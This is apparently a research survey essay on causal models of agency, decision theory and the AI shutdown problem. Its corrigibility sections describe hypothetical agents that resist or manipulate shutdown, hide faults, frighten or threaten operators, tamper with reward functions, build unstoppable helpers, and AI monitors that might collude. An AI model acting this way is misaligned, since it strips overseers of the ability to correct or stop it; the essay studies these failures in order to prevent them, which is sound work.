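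Jørgensen and colleagues require the simple model to predict the effects of interventions on the detailed one. Intervening on the detailed system's mechanisms and then summarizing the result must give the same distribution as translating the intervention into the simple model and working out the result there. They prove that the one-agent diagram passes this test for a system that makes a single decision. The pair responds to changes in the world as one agent that maximizes the reward, even though neither part aims at the reward itself. The single-agent criterion then gives the answer Christiano had expected.

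They also had to rule out empty cases, because anything, even a rock, is an optimal agent for a utility that never changes. A *non-trivial* agent must therefore behave differently in at least two situations. Under certain conditions on the simplification, a group of parts can't form a non-trivial agent if the parts' mechanisms never respond to anything else. The theorem doesn't show which groups of responsive parts will become agents.

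Their main experiment simulates five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who vote on how much their country should pollute. Each citizen benefits from their own country's pollution up to a point and is harmed by the world total. The researchers changed citizens' preferences, as a tax might, and calculated the resulting votes. They then tested whether they could predict each country's pollution by treating it as one agent with a utility function of the same form as a citizen's. The baseline prediction was that changing preferences would not affect pollution.

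| Voting method | Error when countries are agents | Baseline error |
|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 |

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves method picks the outcome with the highest total value to the voters and charges them so that honest voting is their best strategy. This result is unsurprising, because a sum of the citizens' utility functions has the same form as each of them. The median result is more informative, because a median vote doesn't maximize that sum. When a randomly chosen citizen decides, treating the country as an agent predicts worse than assuming no change. But the baseline error is also large, so some of the failure comes from the randomness of the choice.

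Jørgensen and colleagues depart from CIDs by making utility a function of ordinary variables rather than a node. If one agent wants more bicycles and another wants fewer, their utility nodes would be linked by logic rather than cause and effect, so nobody could intervene on one without changing the other. Logical links also arise between a detailed description of a system and a simple one. In a comment on the essay about variables, Jørgensen had written that Pearl's framework would probably not be a good mathematical basis for agency, partly because of the problem of where variables come from. Jørgensen and colleagues still build on that framework in the 2026 paper, but they name factored space models, which Garrabrant and others published in 2024 as a theory of causality between levels of description, as a possible future replacement.

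## 2023 onward: decision theory and shutdown in causal terms

Logical links also make it hard for an agent to compare its options. An agent that knows its own program may be able to work out what it will do. Its other options are then logically impossible, but it still has to compare them with its actual choice. The 2019 diagrams avoid this problem because their decisions come from outside the model. MIRI's researchers treated it as a central puzzle, and in 2023 the causal researchers took up part of it. That year they also worked on an old MIRI problem about agents that let people switch them off.

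### Taking five dollars when ten are on offer

Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the first puzzle with the five-and-ten problem. An agent can take $5 or $10 and cares only about money. The agent and its universe are both short programs, and each can refer to the other's code. The universe program U pays out whatever the agent program A returns. The agent searches for proofs of sentences of the form

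(if A = 5 then U = x) and (if A = 10 then U = y)

If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it returns 5. Otherwise it returns 10.

This agent always takes the $5 if it searches for long enough, even though it looks certain to take the $10. Let P be the sentence "if A = 5 then U = 5, and if A = 10 then U = 0". If P has a proof, the agent will find it and return 5. The first half of P is then true, because the universe pays 5. The second half is also true, because A = 10 is false, and in logic an if-sentence is true whenever its condition is false. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent can prove this too, by the same steps. By Löb's theorem, a formal system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. The agent therefore finds a proof of P and takes the $5.

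More thinking doesn't correct the mistake, since a long search produces it. An agent that looks at short proofs first and acts on whatever it finds will take the $10 here. But if someone rewrites the universe program to do the same thing in a way that is harder to predict, the shortest proof may be spurious. Using probabilities doesn't solve the problem either. An agent that is certain it won't take the $10 gives that action probability 0, so it must divide by zero to work out what would follow. Adding a little uncertainty removes the division by zero but may lead to odd expectations. Suppose an agent almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It will expect going right to come with the other effects of damaged circuits, and will keep left for that reason alone.

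Demski and Garrabrant conclude that agents sometimes need "counterlogicals", which are counterfactuals about logically impossible situations. They note that this rules out most existing accounts of counterfactual reasoning.

Pearl's interventions give an answer once somebody has drawn the diagram and decided which node is the choice. If one arrow runs from the choice to the payoff, do(A = 10) gives $10. But the agent in the puzzle has only two programs, and nothing in them shows which part it may treat as open to choice. The difficulty is worse when the agent's program also runs somewhere else. An intervention on one robot's action leaves the action of an identical robot unchanged, although both actions are outputs of the same program.

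MIRI had considered this approach before. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), Soares and Fallenstein accept that Pearl's interventions can formalize causal decision theory, but find the resulting counterfactuals unsatisfactory. One reason is that causal decision theory recommends low-payoff actions in a broad class of problems where higher payoffs are possible.

### Newcomb's problem on a graph

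The class takes its name from Newcomb's problem. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1 million or nothing. You can take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor that has been right 99% of the time has already put the $1 million in the opaque box if and only if it predicted that you would take only that box.

Causal decision theory counts only what your choice causes. Let q be the probability that the million is in the box. Your choice can't change q, so taking one box is worth q × $1,000,000 and taking both is worth $1,000 more. Evidential decision theory also counts what your choice is evidence for. If you take one box, the million is probably there, so the expected payoff is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. If you take both, it is 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000.

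*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) represents these calculations as operations on a single graph. Your decision and the prediction both affect the payoff. Your policy, which has its own node, affects the decision and the mechanism of the prediction, because the predictor responds to how you are disposed to choose. The policy is therefore a common cause of the decision and the prediction. Unlike a decision in a causal influence diagram (CID), the decision here has a probability distribution, so it can be evidence about the agent who makes it.

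The theories differ in what they do to this graph:

- causal: E[U | do(decision), observations]
- evidential: E[U | decision, observations]
- functional: E[U | do(policy)]

An intervention on the decision cuts the arrow from the policy, so the prediction keeps its old probability and a causal agent takes both boxes. Conditioning on the decision leaves the arrow in place, so the decision is evidence about the policy, and therefore about the prediction, and an evidential agent takes one box. As Yudkowsky and Soares explain in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), MIRI's functional decision theory intervenes on a logical fact, the output of the agent's decision function, while causal decision theory intervenes on a physical fact, what the agent's body does. In the graph, the logical intervention is above the fork and changes both the decision and the prediction, so a functional agent also takes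 one box.

A second version of the problem separates the evidential and functional theories. Both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills the second only if it predicts that the agent would take that box alone on seeing the million in it. Once the agent can see the money, its choice gives no further evidence about what the boxes contain, so causal and evidential agents both take both boxes. The predictor foresees this and usually leaves the second box empty. On average they get 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. An agent with the policy of taking only the second box whenever it sees the million averages 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010. The functional formula selects this policy because it doesn't condition on what the agent sees, a property called updatelessness.

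Demski and Garrabrant show the value of updatelessness with a card game. Alice draws a high or low card and may show it to Bob, who then states his probability p that it is high. Alice loses p² dollars. If she has a low card, showing it costs her nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, and she will lose $1 whenever she draws a high card. Her average loss is then 50 cents. If she never shows a card, Bob says 0.5 every time and she loses 25 cents. An updateless player keeps a low card hidden even after seeing it.

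In a third test, you play a prisoner's dilemma against an agent with the same source code. Each of you does best by defecting, but you both prefer joint cooperation to joint defection. MacDermott and colleagues point out that "intervening on your policy" could mean changing what the code compiles to only on your own machine, or changing what it compiles to everywhere, which also changes the other agent's policy. Functional decision theory uses the second, logical meaning.

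Combining these distinctions gives six theories: the standard three, and a counterpart of each that differs only in whether it updates on observations. The updateful counterpart of functional decision theory seems to be new.

| Theory | Newcomb | Transparent boxes | Twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | one box | both | cooperate |
| Causal | both | both | defect |
| Updateful functional | one box | both | cooperate |
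| Updateless evidential | one box | one box | cooperate |
| Updateless causal | one box | one box | defect |
| Functional | one box | one box | cooperate |

The graphs can also show that a problem is incoherent. Suppose the predictor forecasts whether you will take one box, and you take one box exactly when you see that the second is empty. Every forecast will be wrong, so no predictor could be reliable. The graph would contain a loop, because the prediction would depend on the decision and the decision would depend on the observed prediction. MacDermott and colleagues remove the loop by making the prediction depend on the policy instead.

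### What the agent would have to know

To use causal decision theory, an agent needs to know what each action causes. MacDermott and colleagues note that it could in principle learn this from a randomized trial, provided the predictor couldn't foresee the random assignments. An agent using evidential decision theory only needs to observe what happens to similar agents. But nobody knows how to run the equivalent trial for functional decision theory, which would have to change a program's output everywhere at once. MacDermott and colleagues call this the theory's epistemic problem, and think that solving it would take something like a formal theory of logical causality.

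They suggest updateless evidential decision theory as a substitute. It needs only ordinary probabilities, and seems to disagree with functional decision theory only on problems that philosophers doubt are well defined. But it conditions on the policy, so every policy under consideration needs a positive probability. Demski and Garrabrant point out that standard Bayesian reasoning gives every logical truth probability 1. A Bayesian agent that knows its source code would therefore be certain of its own policy, and would have to divide by zero when it considered any other.

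A real agent would not have worked out everything that follows from its code, so it could be unsure of its policy. It would then need a theory of logical uncertainty, a way to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical facts it has not yet proved. The mechanised graph takes such probabilities as given. The five-and-ten problem is about where those probabilities, and the counterfactuals built on them, should come from, so the 2023 paper leaves it unsolved. Updatelessness is also difficult for an embedded agent like Emmy, because it is supposed to do what its earlier self would have committed to, but that earlier self may never have imagined the agent's current situation.

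The choice of decision theory also affects the safety results. In Newcomb's problem no directed path runs from the choice to the prediction, so the 2021 criterion rules out an instrumental control incentive on the prediction. Yet an evidential agent gives up $1,000 because its choice is evidence about the prediction. A diagram without the dangerous path is therefore reassuring only if the agent reasons causally, a limitation that Everitt and colleagues acknowledged in 2019. MacDermott and colleagues mention proposals in which several AI systems police each other. Each system is expected to do best by exposing the rest, but systems that reason like the cooperating twins might collude. AI systems are also much more likely than people to meet exact copies of themselves, or others that can read their code. MacDermott and colleagues left an analysis of incentives for such agents to future work.

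### A button the agent neither avoids nor seeks

The shutdown problem began with a similar collaboration across institutions. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of betrayal. To prevent this, a very intelligent AI would only have to take control of the explosives or the person first. Armstrong wanted to make the AI indifferent to whether the explosives went off.

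Five years later, he and three MIRI researchers named the general problem in *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015). They call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or helps with its programmers' attempts to correct it or turn it off. It must not deceive or manipulate its programmers, and it should repair broken safety measures or at least report them. It must also preserve the programmers' control when it changes itself or builds other agents. "Embedded Agency" lists corrigibility as an open problem under robust delegation.

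Two obvious remedies fail. The first is to make the agent uncertain about its goal. An agent that knows it should maximize people's inner satisfaction, but not what satisfies them, may study which drugs work best and then resist anyone who tries to stop it from drugging people. The second is to penalize deception. The agent still has a reason to mislead its programmers, so it will look for deceptions the penalty doesn't cover. Soares and colleagues compare adding such a penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element.

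In their model, the agent acts, the programmers press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. Its utility function rewards achieving a normal goal if nobody has pressed the button, and shutting down if somebody has. The researchers want the agent to shut down when told to, to have no incentive to prevent or cause a press, to build only agents that also obey shutdown commands, and otherwise to pursue its normal goal.

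The size of the shutdown reward, c, matters. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the agent gets a reward of 10 if it works honestly and nobody presses the button, and that the chance of a press is 50%. By giving up 1 unit of reward, it can either hide a fault, which lowers the chance to 10%, or frighten the programmers, which raises it to 90%.

| First action | Expected utility | With c = 5 | With c = 10 | With c = 15 |
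|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work honestly | 5 + 0.5c | 7.5 | 10 | 12.5 |
| Hide the fault | 8.1 + 0.1c | 8.6 | 9.1 | 9.6 |
| Frighten people | 0.9 + 0.9c | 5.4 | 9.9 | 14.4 |

The agent hides the fault if c is below 7.75 and frightens people into pressing the button if c is above 10.25. Soares and colleagues prove that whenever such manipulative actions exist, a low enough c encourages the first kind and a high enough c encourages the second. In their simple model, the designer can avoid both by setting c to the most the agent could earn without a press, which is 10 here.

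*Shutdown-seeking AI (2024)* proposes deliberately using the second failure, by giving an AI the goal of being shut down. If the AI escaped control, it would turn itself off. The paper argues that the risk of the AI manipulating people into shutting it down is less serious than Soares and colleagues thought, because an AI with access to its own off-button could press it instead.

Utility indifference, Armstrong's method, has the agent calculate the compensation itself. When a press occurs, it receives whatever it would have expected to earn without one. The value of the shutdown case then cancels out of its first decision, and it maximizes

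E[normal reward | no press]

In effect, it plans as if nobody will ever press the button. *Utility indifference*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, adds that an agent that can modify itself should also want to keep the button working. The compensation doesn't achieve this, because an agent that ignores the possibility of a press has no reason to maintain equipment that matters only after the button is pressed. For the same reason, it may build helpers that nobody can stop.

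### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, restated the problem as a causal influence diagram. Every shutdown problem contains the path

first decision → human's request → second decision → shutdown → human's utility

The agent makes both decisions. Shutdown has a separate node from the second decision because an agent may try to shut down but fail, for example if its helpers keep running. The diagram also includes the human's utility, which the 2015 model left out. Zero utility stands for an acceptable outcome, and a policy is beneficial if its expected utility for the human is at least zero.

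Their running example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking. It can shape the conversation so that a user doesn't ask it to stop, or open a new window after being told to. Carey and Everitt define three conditions that would keep the user in control:

- *Obedience*: the system shuts down whenever the human requests it, so P(shutdown | do(request)) = 1.
- *Vigilance*: the human requests shutdown whenever, given what they know, they would expect to be worse off if the system continued.
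- *Caution*: shutting the system down would leave the human with an expected utility of at least zero.

A policy that meets all three conditions is *shutdown instructable*. Without the third, even an honest system could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable.

Such a policy is always beneficial. Whenever continuing looks worse than shutdown, a vigilant human asks the system to stop, and an obedient system stops. In all other cases, continuing is expected to be at least as good as shutdown. The policy therefore does at least as well as shutting down every time, and caution guarantees that shutting down every time is worth at least zero.

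A system could also do what people want without waiting to be told. Carey and Everitt call a policy *shutdown aligned* if it shuts down whenever a vigilant human would ask it to. In one example, a shutdown-aligned chatbot manipulates its users into asking for the opposite of what they want, then does the opposite of what they ask. It therefore shuts down for exactly the users who want it to. But if the users' values changed so that they simply wanted it to obey, its expected utility for them would be −1, compared with 0 for shutting down.

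Turner had suggested in 2020 that people want corrigible systems because such systems don't obstruct them if they change their minds. Michael Dennis added that corrigibility might be the only way to achieve this. Carey and Everitt proved a version of both ideas, showing that a policy is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if people do at least as well with it as with shutdown, however their values change, provided the change doesn't make vigilant people careless.

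This definition permits some manipulation. A system could manipulate people into giving it more computing power while curing cancer, as long as the overall effect was good enough that a vigilant human wouldn't stop it. Soares and colleagues would not call that system corrigible, because their definition forbids even trying to manipulate people. Carey and Everitt judge a system by its behaviour because behaviour is easier to test than intentions.

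### Which designs meet the conditions

Carey and Everitt then worked out what four designs would need in order to keep people in control.

| Design | Guarantee | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | obedience to requests that actually occur, vigilance, caution | indifference keeps the human vigilant; the agent can still obey after its preferred first action; caution comes for free |
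| Causal indifference | full instructability | indifference leads to vigilance and caution; obedience is possible |
| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning | shutdown alignment only | the agent learns the human's values exactly and controls its own shutdown; the human never asks needlessly |
| Constrained optimization | full instructability | some policy meets all three conditions; the agent can calculate them |

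Causal indifference is Jessica Taylor's 2016 proposal, the precursor of path-specific objectives. It maximizes

E[normal reward | do(no request)] + E[shutdown reward | do(request)]

A causally indifferent agent always counts both the case where shutdown is requested and the case where it isn't, so it gains nothing by making a request more or less likely, and it prepares for both. Suppose an agent is building a helper that earns 10 without a stop switch and 9 with one, and the agent loses k if anything is still running after a shutdown request. A utility-indifferent agent compares 10 with 9 and leaves out the switch. A causally indifferent agent compares 10 − k with 9, so it includes the switch if k is more than 1.

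Neither design gives the agent a reason to keep people well informed. In one of Carey and Everitt's examples, manipulating an operator raises the agent's reward but sometimes stops the operator from requesting a shutdown they want. Both kinds of indifferent agent manipulate the operator and obey whatever request they get. The result is worth −1/4 to the operator, so shutting the agent down would have been better.

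The third design, CIRL, has the agent learn the human's values by watching their behaviour while trying to satisfy them. It fails if the agent starts with the wrong idea of how the human behaves. In another example, the agent expects manipulation to distort people's reports in a predictable way, and plans to decode them. If people report accurately, the decoded answers are wrong and the expected utility is −2/3. Leaving people alone and doing what they say would have yielded 2/3 in either case.

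Carey and Everitt's own algorithm maximizes any reward subject to the three conditions. It works by construction, but it needs the human's true utility function to calculate vigilance and caution. If designers had that function, they could just tell the agent to maximize it. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that this makes the algorithm unsatisfactory as it stands, and hope that other methods can approximate the conditions. For example, AI advisers could debate a plan in front of the human, and designers could favour actions with small or reversible effects.

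*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) uses a weaker test, which lets an agent resist for a while or influence the decision to stop it, as long as it eventually shuts down. The paper describes corrigibility in the original sense as an open problem.

### Planning in a world without the button

Koen Holtman, an independent researcher in Eindhoven, approached the problem as a safety engineer. Holtman's *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) simulates an agent that runs a car factory. Petrol cars are worth 2 each until people press a button to ban them, and −2 afterwards. Electric cars are always worth 1. The agent can lobby to delay the ban by giving up one car per step, and an ordinary reward maximizer does so. Holtman adds a balancing term that takes effect when the button is pressed, much like Armstrong's compensation, and the agent stops lobbying.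 It then invests as if the ban would never come. In one run, it interrupts production to improve the petrol line just before the button is pressed, and never uses the improvement.

Holtman argues that the 2015 paper's negative result came partly from its model, in which the utility function is outside the universe and nothing can change it. An agent in such a model has no reason to protect the function that makes it shut down. When Holtman put the function inside the simulated world, the agent protected it unless offered a large enough bribe to change it.

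*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) rebuilt these designs with causal influence diagrams. Each agent has one diagram of the world it learns about and acts in, and another of an imaginary world in which it plans. For a stop button, the designer leaves the button's effect out of the imaginary world. The agent may predict that someone will press the button, but it plans as if the press changes nothing, so it has no direct reason to prevent it. In the real world, a separate rule stops the agent when someone presses the button.

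A second design lets people type an improved reward function into a terminal. Suppose the agent can either make 10 paperclips or type in a function that gives a reward of 10^10000. If it plans with an accurate model of the world, it will type in the function. Holtman redirects the arrows in the planning diagram so that all future rewards depend on the function already in place, as in the designs that address reward tampering by ignoring later changes to the function. The agent then makes paperclips.

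Holtman also describes incentives that remain. The agent doesn't care what signal the terminal sends in future, but it may still want the terminal's metal for paperclips. It might also threaten people to make them help, which would work better if they couldn't reach the stop button first. Holtman recommends further layers of protection, such as placing the terminal far from the factory and keeping cheaper scrap metal near the factory.

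### Agents that build other agents

Holtman doubts that a philosophical breakthrough will make AI safe, and counts a design as progress if it removes one failure and makes the remaining ones easier to see. Holtman deliberately leaves any learned model of the agent's own computation out of the planning worlds, so puzzles about self-knowledge don't arise. For Carey and Everitt, a solution is a theorem that gives designers the conditions that would keep people in control. Soares and colleagues studied the shutdown button only as a small model of a larger problem. They hoped for an agent that in some sense understands that it may be flawed, but said they were not close to being able to formalize one.

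An agent that builds successors is a hard case for all three. Soares and colleagues explicitly require that successors be obedient. Holtman claims to meet this requirement in the 2019 paper, but partly by assumption. An extra penalty makes the car agent choose a second petrol line that it can stop. However, the penalty counts only finished cars, so it doesn't cover a helper that makes engines. Holtman assumes that advanced agents will usually want to keep control of their helpers anyway, in case their plans change. The 2021 paper adds a rule that stops the agent when its projected power, including that of its helpers, passes a limit. But a helper that is already running would keep going, and Holtman says the general problem of stopping helpers is unsolved.

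Carey and Everitt include the requirement in their definition of shutdown, which is met only when the agent and all its subagents have stopped. A system therefore cannot meet the definition while a copy of it is still running. Applying the definition requires knowing what counts as a subagent. In an awkward example from Holtman's earlier paper, the factory agent founds and subsidizes a hobby club where people build petrol engines for fun. When someone presses the button, the agent can stop the subsidies, but it is unclear whether it should also disband the club or prevent the members from starting another with their own money.

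## From 2024: what a capable agent must know about its world

The shutdown conditions and the earlier incentive criteria both assume that someone has already drawn a correct causal diagram. Designers often know too little about a complicated environment to draw one. From 2024, the causal researchers looked for the missing knowledge in the agent itself. They argued that an agent that copes well enough with its world must have learned how that world works, and that people may be able to extract this knowledge.

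The idea is older than AI safety. The "good regulator theorem", published by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby in 1970, shows only that some optimal controller follows a fixed rule, which could be to do the same thing in every situation. This is weaker than the claim people often cite the theorem to prove, that every good controller contains a model of what it controls.

### Adapting to a changed environment

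Richens and Everitt (2024) proved a stronger result in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. Their agent makes one decision in pursuit of one utility. Its environment is a set of chance variables linked by causal arrows, and the agent may never observe some of the variables. An experimenter then changes the environment through local interventions, which replace a variable's value with some function of that value alone. For example, the experimenter might fix the variable, add a constant to it, or swap yes and no. The experimenter can also mix interventions, applying each with some probability. The agent knows which change has happened and must choose a policy without further training. Its regret, δ, is how far its expected utility falls short of the best possible in the changed environment.

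Richens and Everitt compare this to a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has had a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. To make good decisions there without first experimenting on the patients, the doctor has to know how the treatment, the diseases and the symptoms affect one another.

If an agent has zero regret after every mixture of local interventions, its policies determine the whole causal graph of the variables that affect its utility, along with all their probabilities. If its regret is at most δ, they determine an approximate model P′ with

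|P′(v | parents of v) − P(v | parents of v)| ≤ γ(δ)

for every variable. The error bound γ is zero when δ is zero and grows in proportion to δ when δ is small. The approximate graph may omit weak arrows but never contains false ones. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find low-regret policies.

The theorem assumes that the best policy depends on the environment, since otherwise the agent would have nothing to learn. It also assumes that the task is *unmediated*, meaning that the decision affects utility only directly, not by changing anything else in the environment. Even then, it holds only for "almost all" environments. The exceptions are finely balanced cases, such as one where a variable changes how much the utility varies but not its average.

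The proof relies on finding the point at which the agent switches from one decision to another. Suppose a doctor must decide whether to give a painkiller, which doesn't affect any disease. In this invented example, it is worth 3 to a patient with disease Y and costs 1 for a patient without it. The experimenter cures everyone of disease X, after which an unknown share p of them have Y. The experimenter then mixes these patients with others who have been cured of both diseases, so that a fraction q comes from the first group. The painkiller's average value is now

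3pq − (1 − pq) = 4pq − 1

so the doctor prescribes it when q is above 1/(4p). If the switch comes at q = 0.5, then p = 0.5. In theory the experimenter can also give everybody disease X and repeat the procedure. If the switch now comes at q = 0.3125, then p = 0.8. Disease X therefore makes Y more common. The experimenter has found a causal link between two hidden diseases just by watching what the doctor prescribes.

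The full proof works backwards from the utility, one variable at a time. The experimenter needs to know the utility function and have a list of the variables. An imperfect doctor might switch slightly too early or too late, which would make the estimates of p slightly wrong.

Richens and Everitt tried this procedure on 1,000 random environments, each with two hidden yes-or-no variables. They allowed the agents a regret of up to 30% of the difference in value between the two decisions. The procedure still identified the direction of the causal arrow in about 90% of the environments, compared with 50% for guessing. The agents were simulated and chose at random whenever the worse decision was within the allowed regret. So the experiment shows that the procedure works even when agents make mistakes, but not that trained AI systems adapt this well.

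The theorem also limits what training can achieve. Suppose a system learns to predict labels from features, but neither the data nor anything else in its training shows whether the features cause the labels or the labels cause the features. Then no learning method can guarantee that the system will adapt to every change in the features and labels.

### Pursuing many goals

Most AI agents act over many steps and change their surroundings, which the 2024 theorem excludes. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a result for such agents when they can pursue many goals in one environment, rather than one goal in many environments.

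The environment has a finite set of states, and P is the fixed probability that a given action moves it from one state to another. The agent sees the state, has at least two actions, and can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and report the fault. The *depth* of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. An agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

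Anyone who can give such an agent goals and watch what it does can calculate an estimate P̂ of each probability, with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For an event with probability 0.5, an optimal agent with n = 101 gives an error of at most 0.07. With n = 10,001, the bound is about 0.02 even for an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as an optimal one. An agent with any guaranteed rate of success at very long tasks must therefore have an accurate model. The bound is much weaker for rare events, relative to their probability. If an event has probability 0.001, the estimate from an optimal agent with n = 101 could be wrong by more than four times that probability. A safety engineer might therefore learn little about rare accidents from the model.

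The proof again uses the point at which the agent's choice switches. Suppose a door opens on 70% of attempts. The agent can choose between two goals that start with different actions. One is to try the door ten times and have it open at most r times, and the other is to have it open more than r times. An optimal agent chooses "more than r" for r up to 6 and "at most r" from r = 7, because 7 is the median number of successes. The estimate of the door's success rate is then (7 − ½)/10 = 0.65. With 100 attempts, the switch comes at r = 70 and the estimate is 0.695.

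This doesn't work for an agent whose goals all have to be achieved by its next action. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to succeed, but not how likely. Richens and colleagues prove that an optimal agent of this kind may reveal nothing about the probabilities.

They tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents learned from 500 to 10,000 steps of random exploration. The table shows the average error in the recovered probabilities.

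| Maximum goal depth | 500 steps | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

The agents failed completely at some goals, so they didn't satisfy the theorem's assumption, but the procedure still recovered fairly accurate models from their behaviour alone. These agents had learned explicit models and used them to plan, though the procedure had no access to those models. People disagree about agents trained without an explicit model, and the experiment didn't test any, so the paper's only evidence about them is the theorem.

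Richens and colleagues note that the theorem shows only that the agent's policy contains a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. The model also contains less causal information than the one in the 2024 theorem. If two variables change in the same step, the probabilities usually don't show which one affects the other. An agent that can adapt to new environments therefore needs to know more than one that can only pursue new goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the 2025 result to agents that can't observe everything, and proves that less general agents also contain enough information to recover a model.

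### A world model that fits inside the world

In "Embedded Agency", Demski and Garrabrant argue that an agent smaller than its world can't hold the true hypothesis about it. The two theorems imply that a capable enough agent must hold something very close to the truth. These claims are compatible because the agent in the theorems is outside the world it models.

The 2024 theorem assumes that the task is unmediated, meaning that the agent's decision affects its utility and nothing else that matters. The experimenter can change any chance variable but not the decision. The recovered model covers only the variables that affect the utility, so it doesn't have to describe how the agent makes its decision. Richens and Everitt think the theorem would hold without the unmediated assumption, which they made mainly to simplify the proofs. Friedl and colleagues cite a partial extension by Ceriscioli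 and Mohan. But an agent can affect its environment and still be separate from it, as Alexei is from his video game.

The agent in the 2025 theorem changes its environment, but its policy is a mathematical function that nothing in the environment can read or alter. The theorem also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, which rules out permanent damage. Emmy, by contrast, can permanently damage both her environment and herself.

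Neither theorem limits the size of the agent, which matters when the agent is part of its environment. The environment in the experiment has 20 possible states, so it can store at most log₂ 20, or about 4.3, bits of information. A model of it has to cover 100 combinations of state and action, which would take 100 bits even at one bit each. An agent made out of that environment therefore could not store the model that the procedure recovers.

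Larger worlds can be easier in this respect if their laws are simple. The rules of the Game of Life, for example, fit into a few lines, so a small agent on the grid could store them. But it couldn't store the state of every cell, and the 2025 theorem assumes the agent sees the whole state.

The theorem implies that if Emmy can't hold an accurate model of her world, she can't succeed reliably at every long task in it. Richens and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about worlds that are too complicated to learn, where they expect agents to have to keep learning as they act. The theorems bound how wrong a capable agent's model can be, but they don't address Demski and Garrabrant's question of how an agent should reason when all its hypotheses are wrong.

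### Two theories that start from inside

Late in 2025, two papers from outside MIRI treated the agent as part of its world from the start. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by a team at Google that included Marcus Hutter, still requires the agent's hypotheses to include the true one, which describes the real universe with the agent in it. If this condition, called a *grain of truth*, is met, the agent's predictions converge on the correct probabilities, even if other agents keep learning and changing their behaviour.

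The grain of truth is a form of realizability. It is hard to satisfy here because each agent's hypotheses must include other agents that are forming hypotheses about it. The paper solves this with reflective oracles. Like AIXI, the resulting agents consider every computable possibility and favour simple ones, but each possibility they consider is a whole universe.

These agents favor simple universes, so they expect others to resemble them. Suppose, for illustration, that describing one player in a game takes 1,000 bits. Describing two unrelated players takes 2,000 bits, but describing two copies of the same player takes perhaps 1,010. If each extra bit halves a universe's prior weight, the universe with two copies starts out 2⁹⁹⁰ times as likely as the one with unrelated players. This gives the agent a reason to cooperate with its copies, like the evidential agents in the twin prisoner's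 dilemma.

The paper introduces new equilibrium concepts for such agents. In a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, each agent's policy is the best one given its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its behaviour is correlated with that of others. The paper proves that its agents always come arbitrarily close to such an equilibrium if they satisfy the grain-of-truth condition. They can therefore believe the truth about a world that contains them, but they are idealized agents that need a reflective oracle, which nobody could build. The theory addresses Emmy's need to model herself but not her small size.

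*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) starts from the agent's small size instead. The hypothesis is that an agent in a world much bigger than itself should keep adapting, because it may lack the capacity to learn one permanent solution. Researchers usually model this limited capacity by imposing a limit on the agent's memory or computing power, but Lewandowski and colleagues derive the limit from the fact that the agent is part of the world.

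The agent's world is a *universal-local environment*, such as the Game of Life. It consists of infinitely many cells that all follow the same local rule, and it can run any computer program. An agent is a finite region of cells with an input, an output and an internal state. If the region's boundary lies in a suitable place, the rest of the world behaves towards the agent like an ordinary, partially observed reinforcement learning environment. Since the region has a finite number of internal states, some patterns of behaviour are always too complicated for it to produce.

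Lewandowski and colleagues propose that such an agent should maximize its *interactivity*:

K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour | past behaviour)

Here K is the length of the shortest program that produces the behaviour, and in the second term that program can also use the agent's past. An agent that always does the same thing scores about zero, because its behaviour has a very short description even without its past. One that acts at random also scores about zero, because its past doesn't help to describe its future. An agent that memorizes 1,000 random digits and then recites them scores about 1,000 digits, but needs enough memory to hold them. In general, an agent's highest possible score lies between αC and C, give or take a constant, where C is its capacity and α is a fraction below 1.

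They also prove that an agent that stops learning scores below its maximum. This is partly true by definition. In the version of interactivity they use for learning agents, the score is the difference between the errors of a frozen predictor and those of one that keeps learning, so it is zero if the learning predictor freezes too. Lewandowski and colleagues describe the link between interactivity and adaptability as speculative.

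In the experiment, an agent sees only its own previous actions and tries to produce new ones that it can learn to predict but couldn't have predicted without learning. Deep networks with a standard nonlinear step between their layers soon failed, while deep networks without that step continued to succeed and did much better with more layers. Because the experiment tests learning algorithms and has no world outside the agent, it gives little evidence about how an embedded agent should model its surroundings.

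In the grid theory, an agent can be made of the same cells as its world and be smaller than that world, but the theory drops the requirement that the agent have a true hypothesis. Someone outside the grid must also decide which cells count as the agent.

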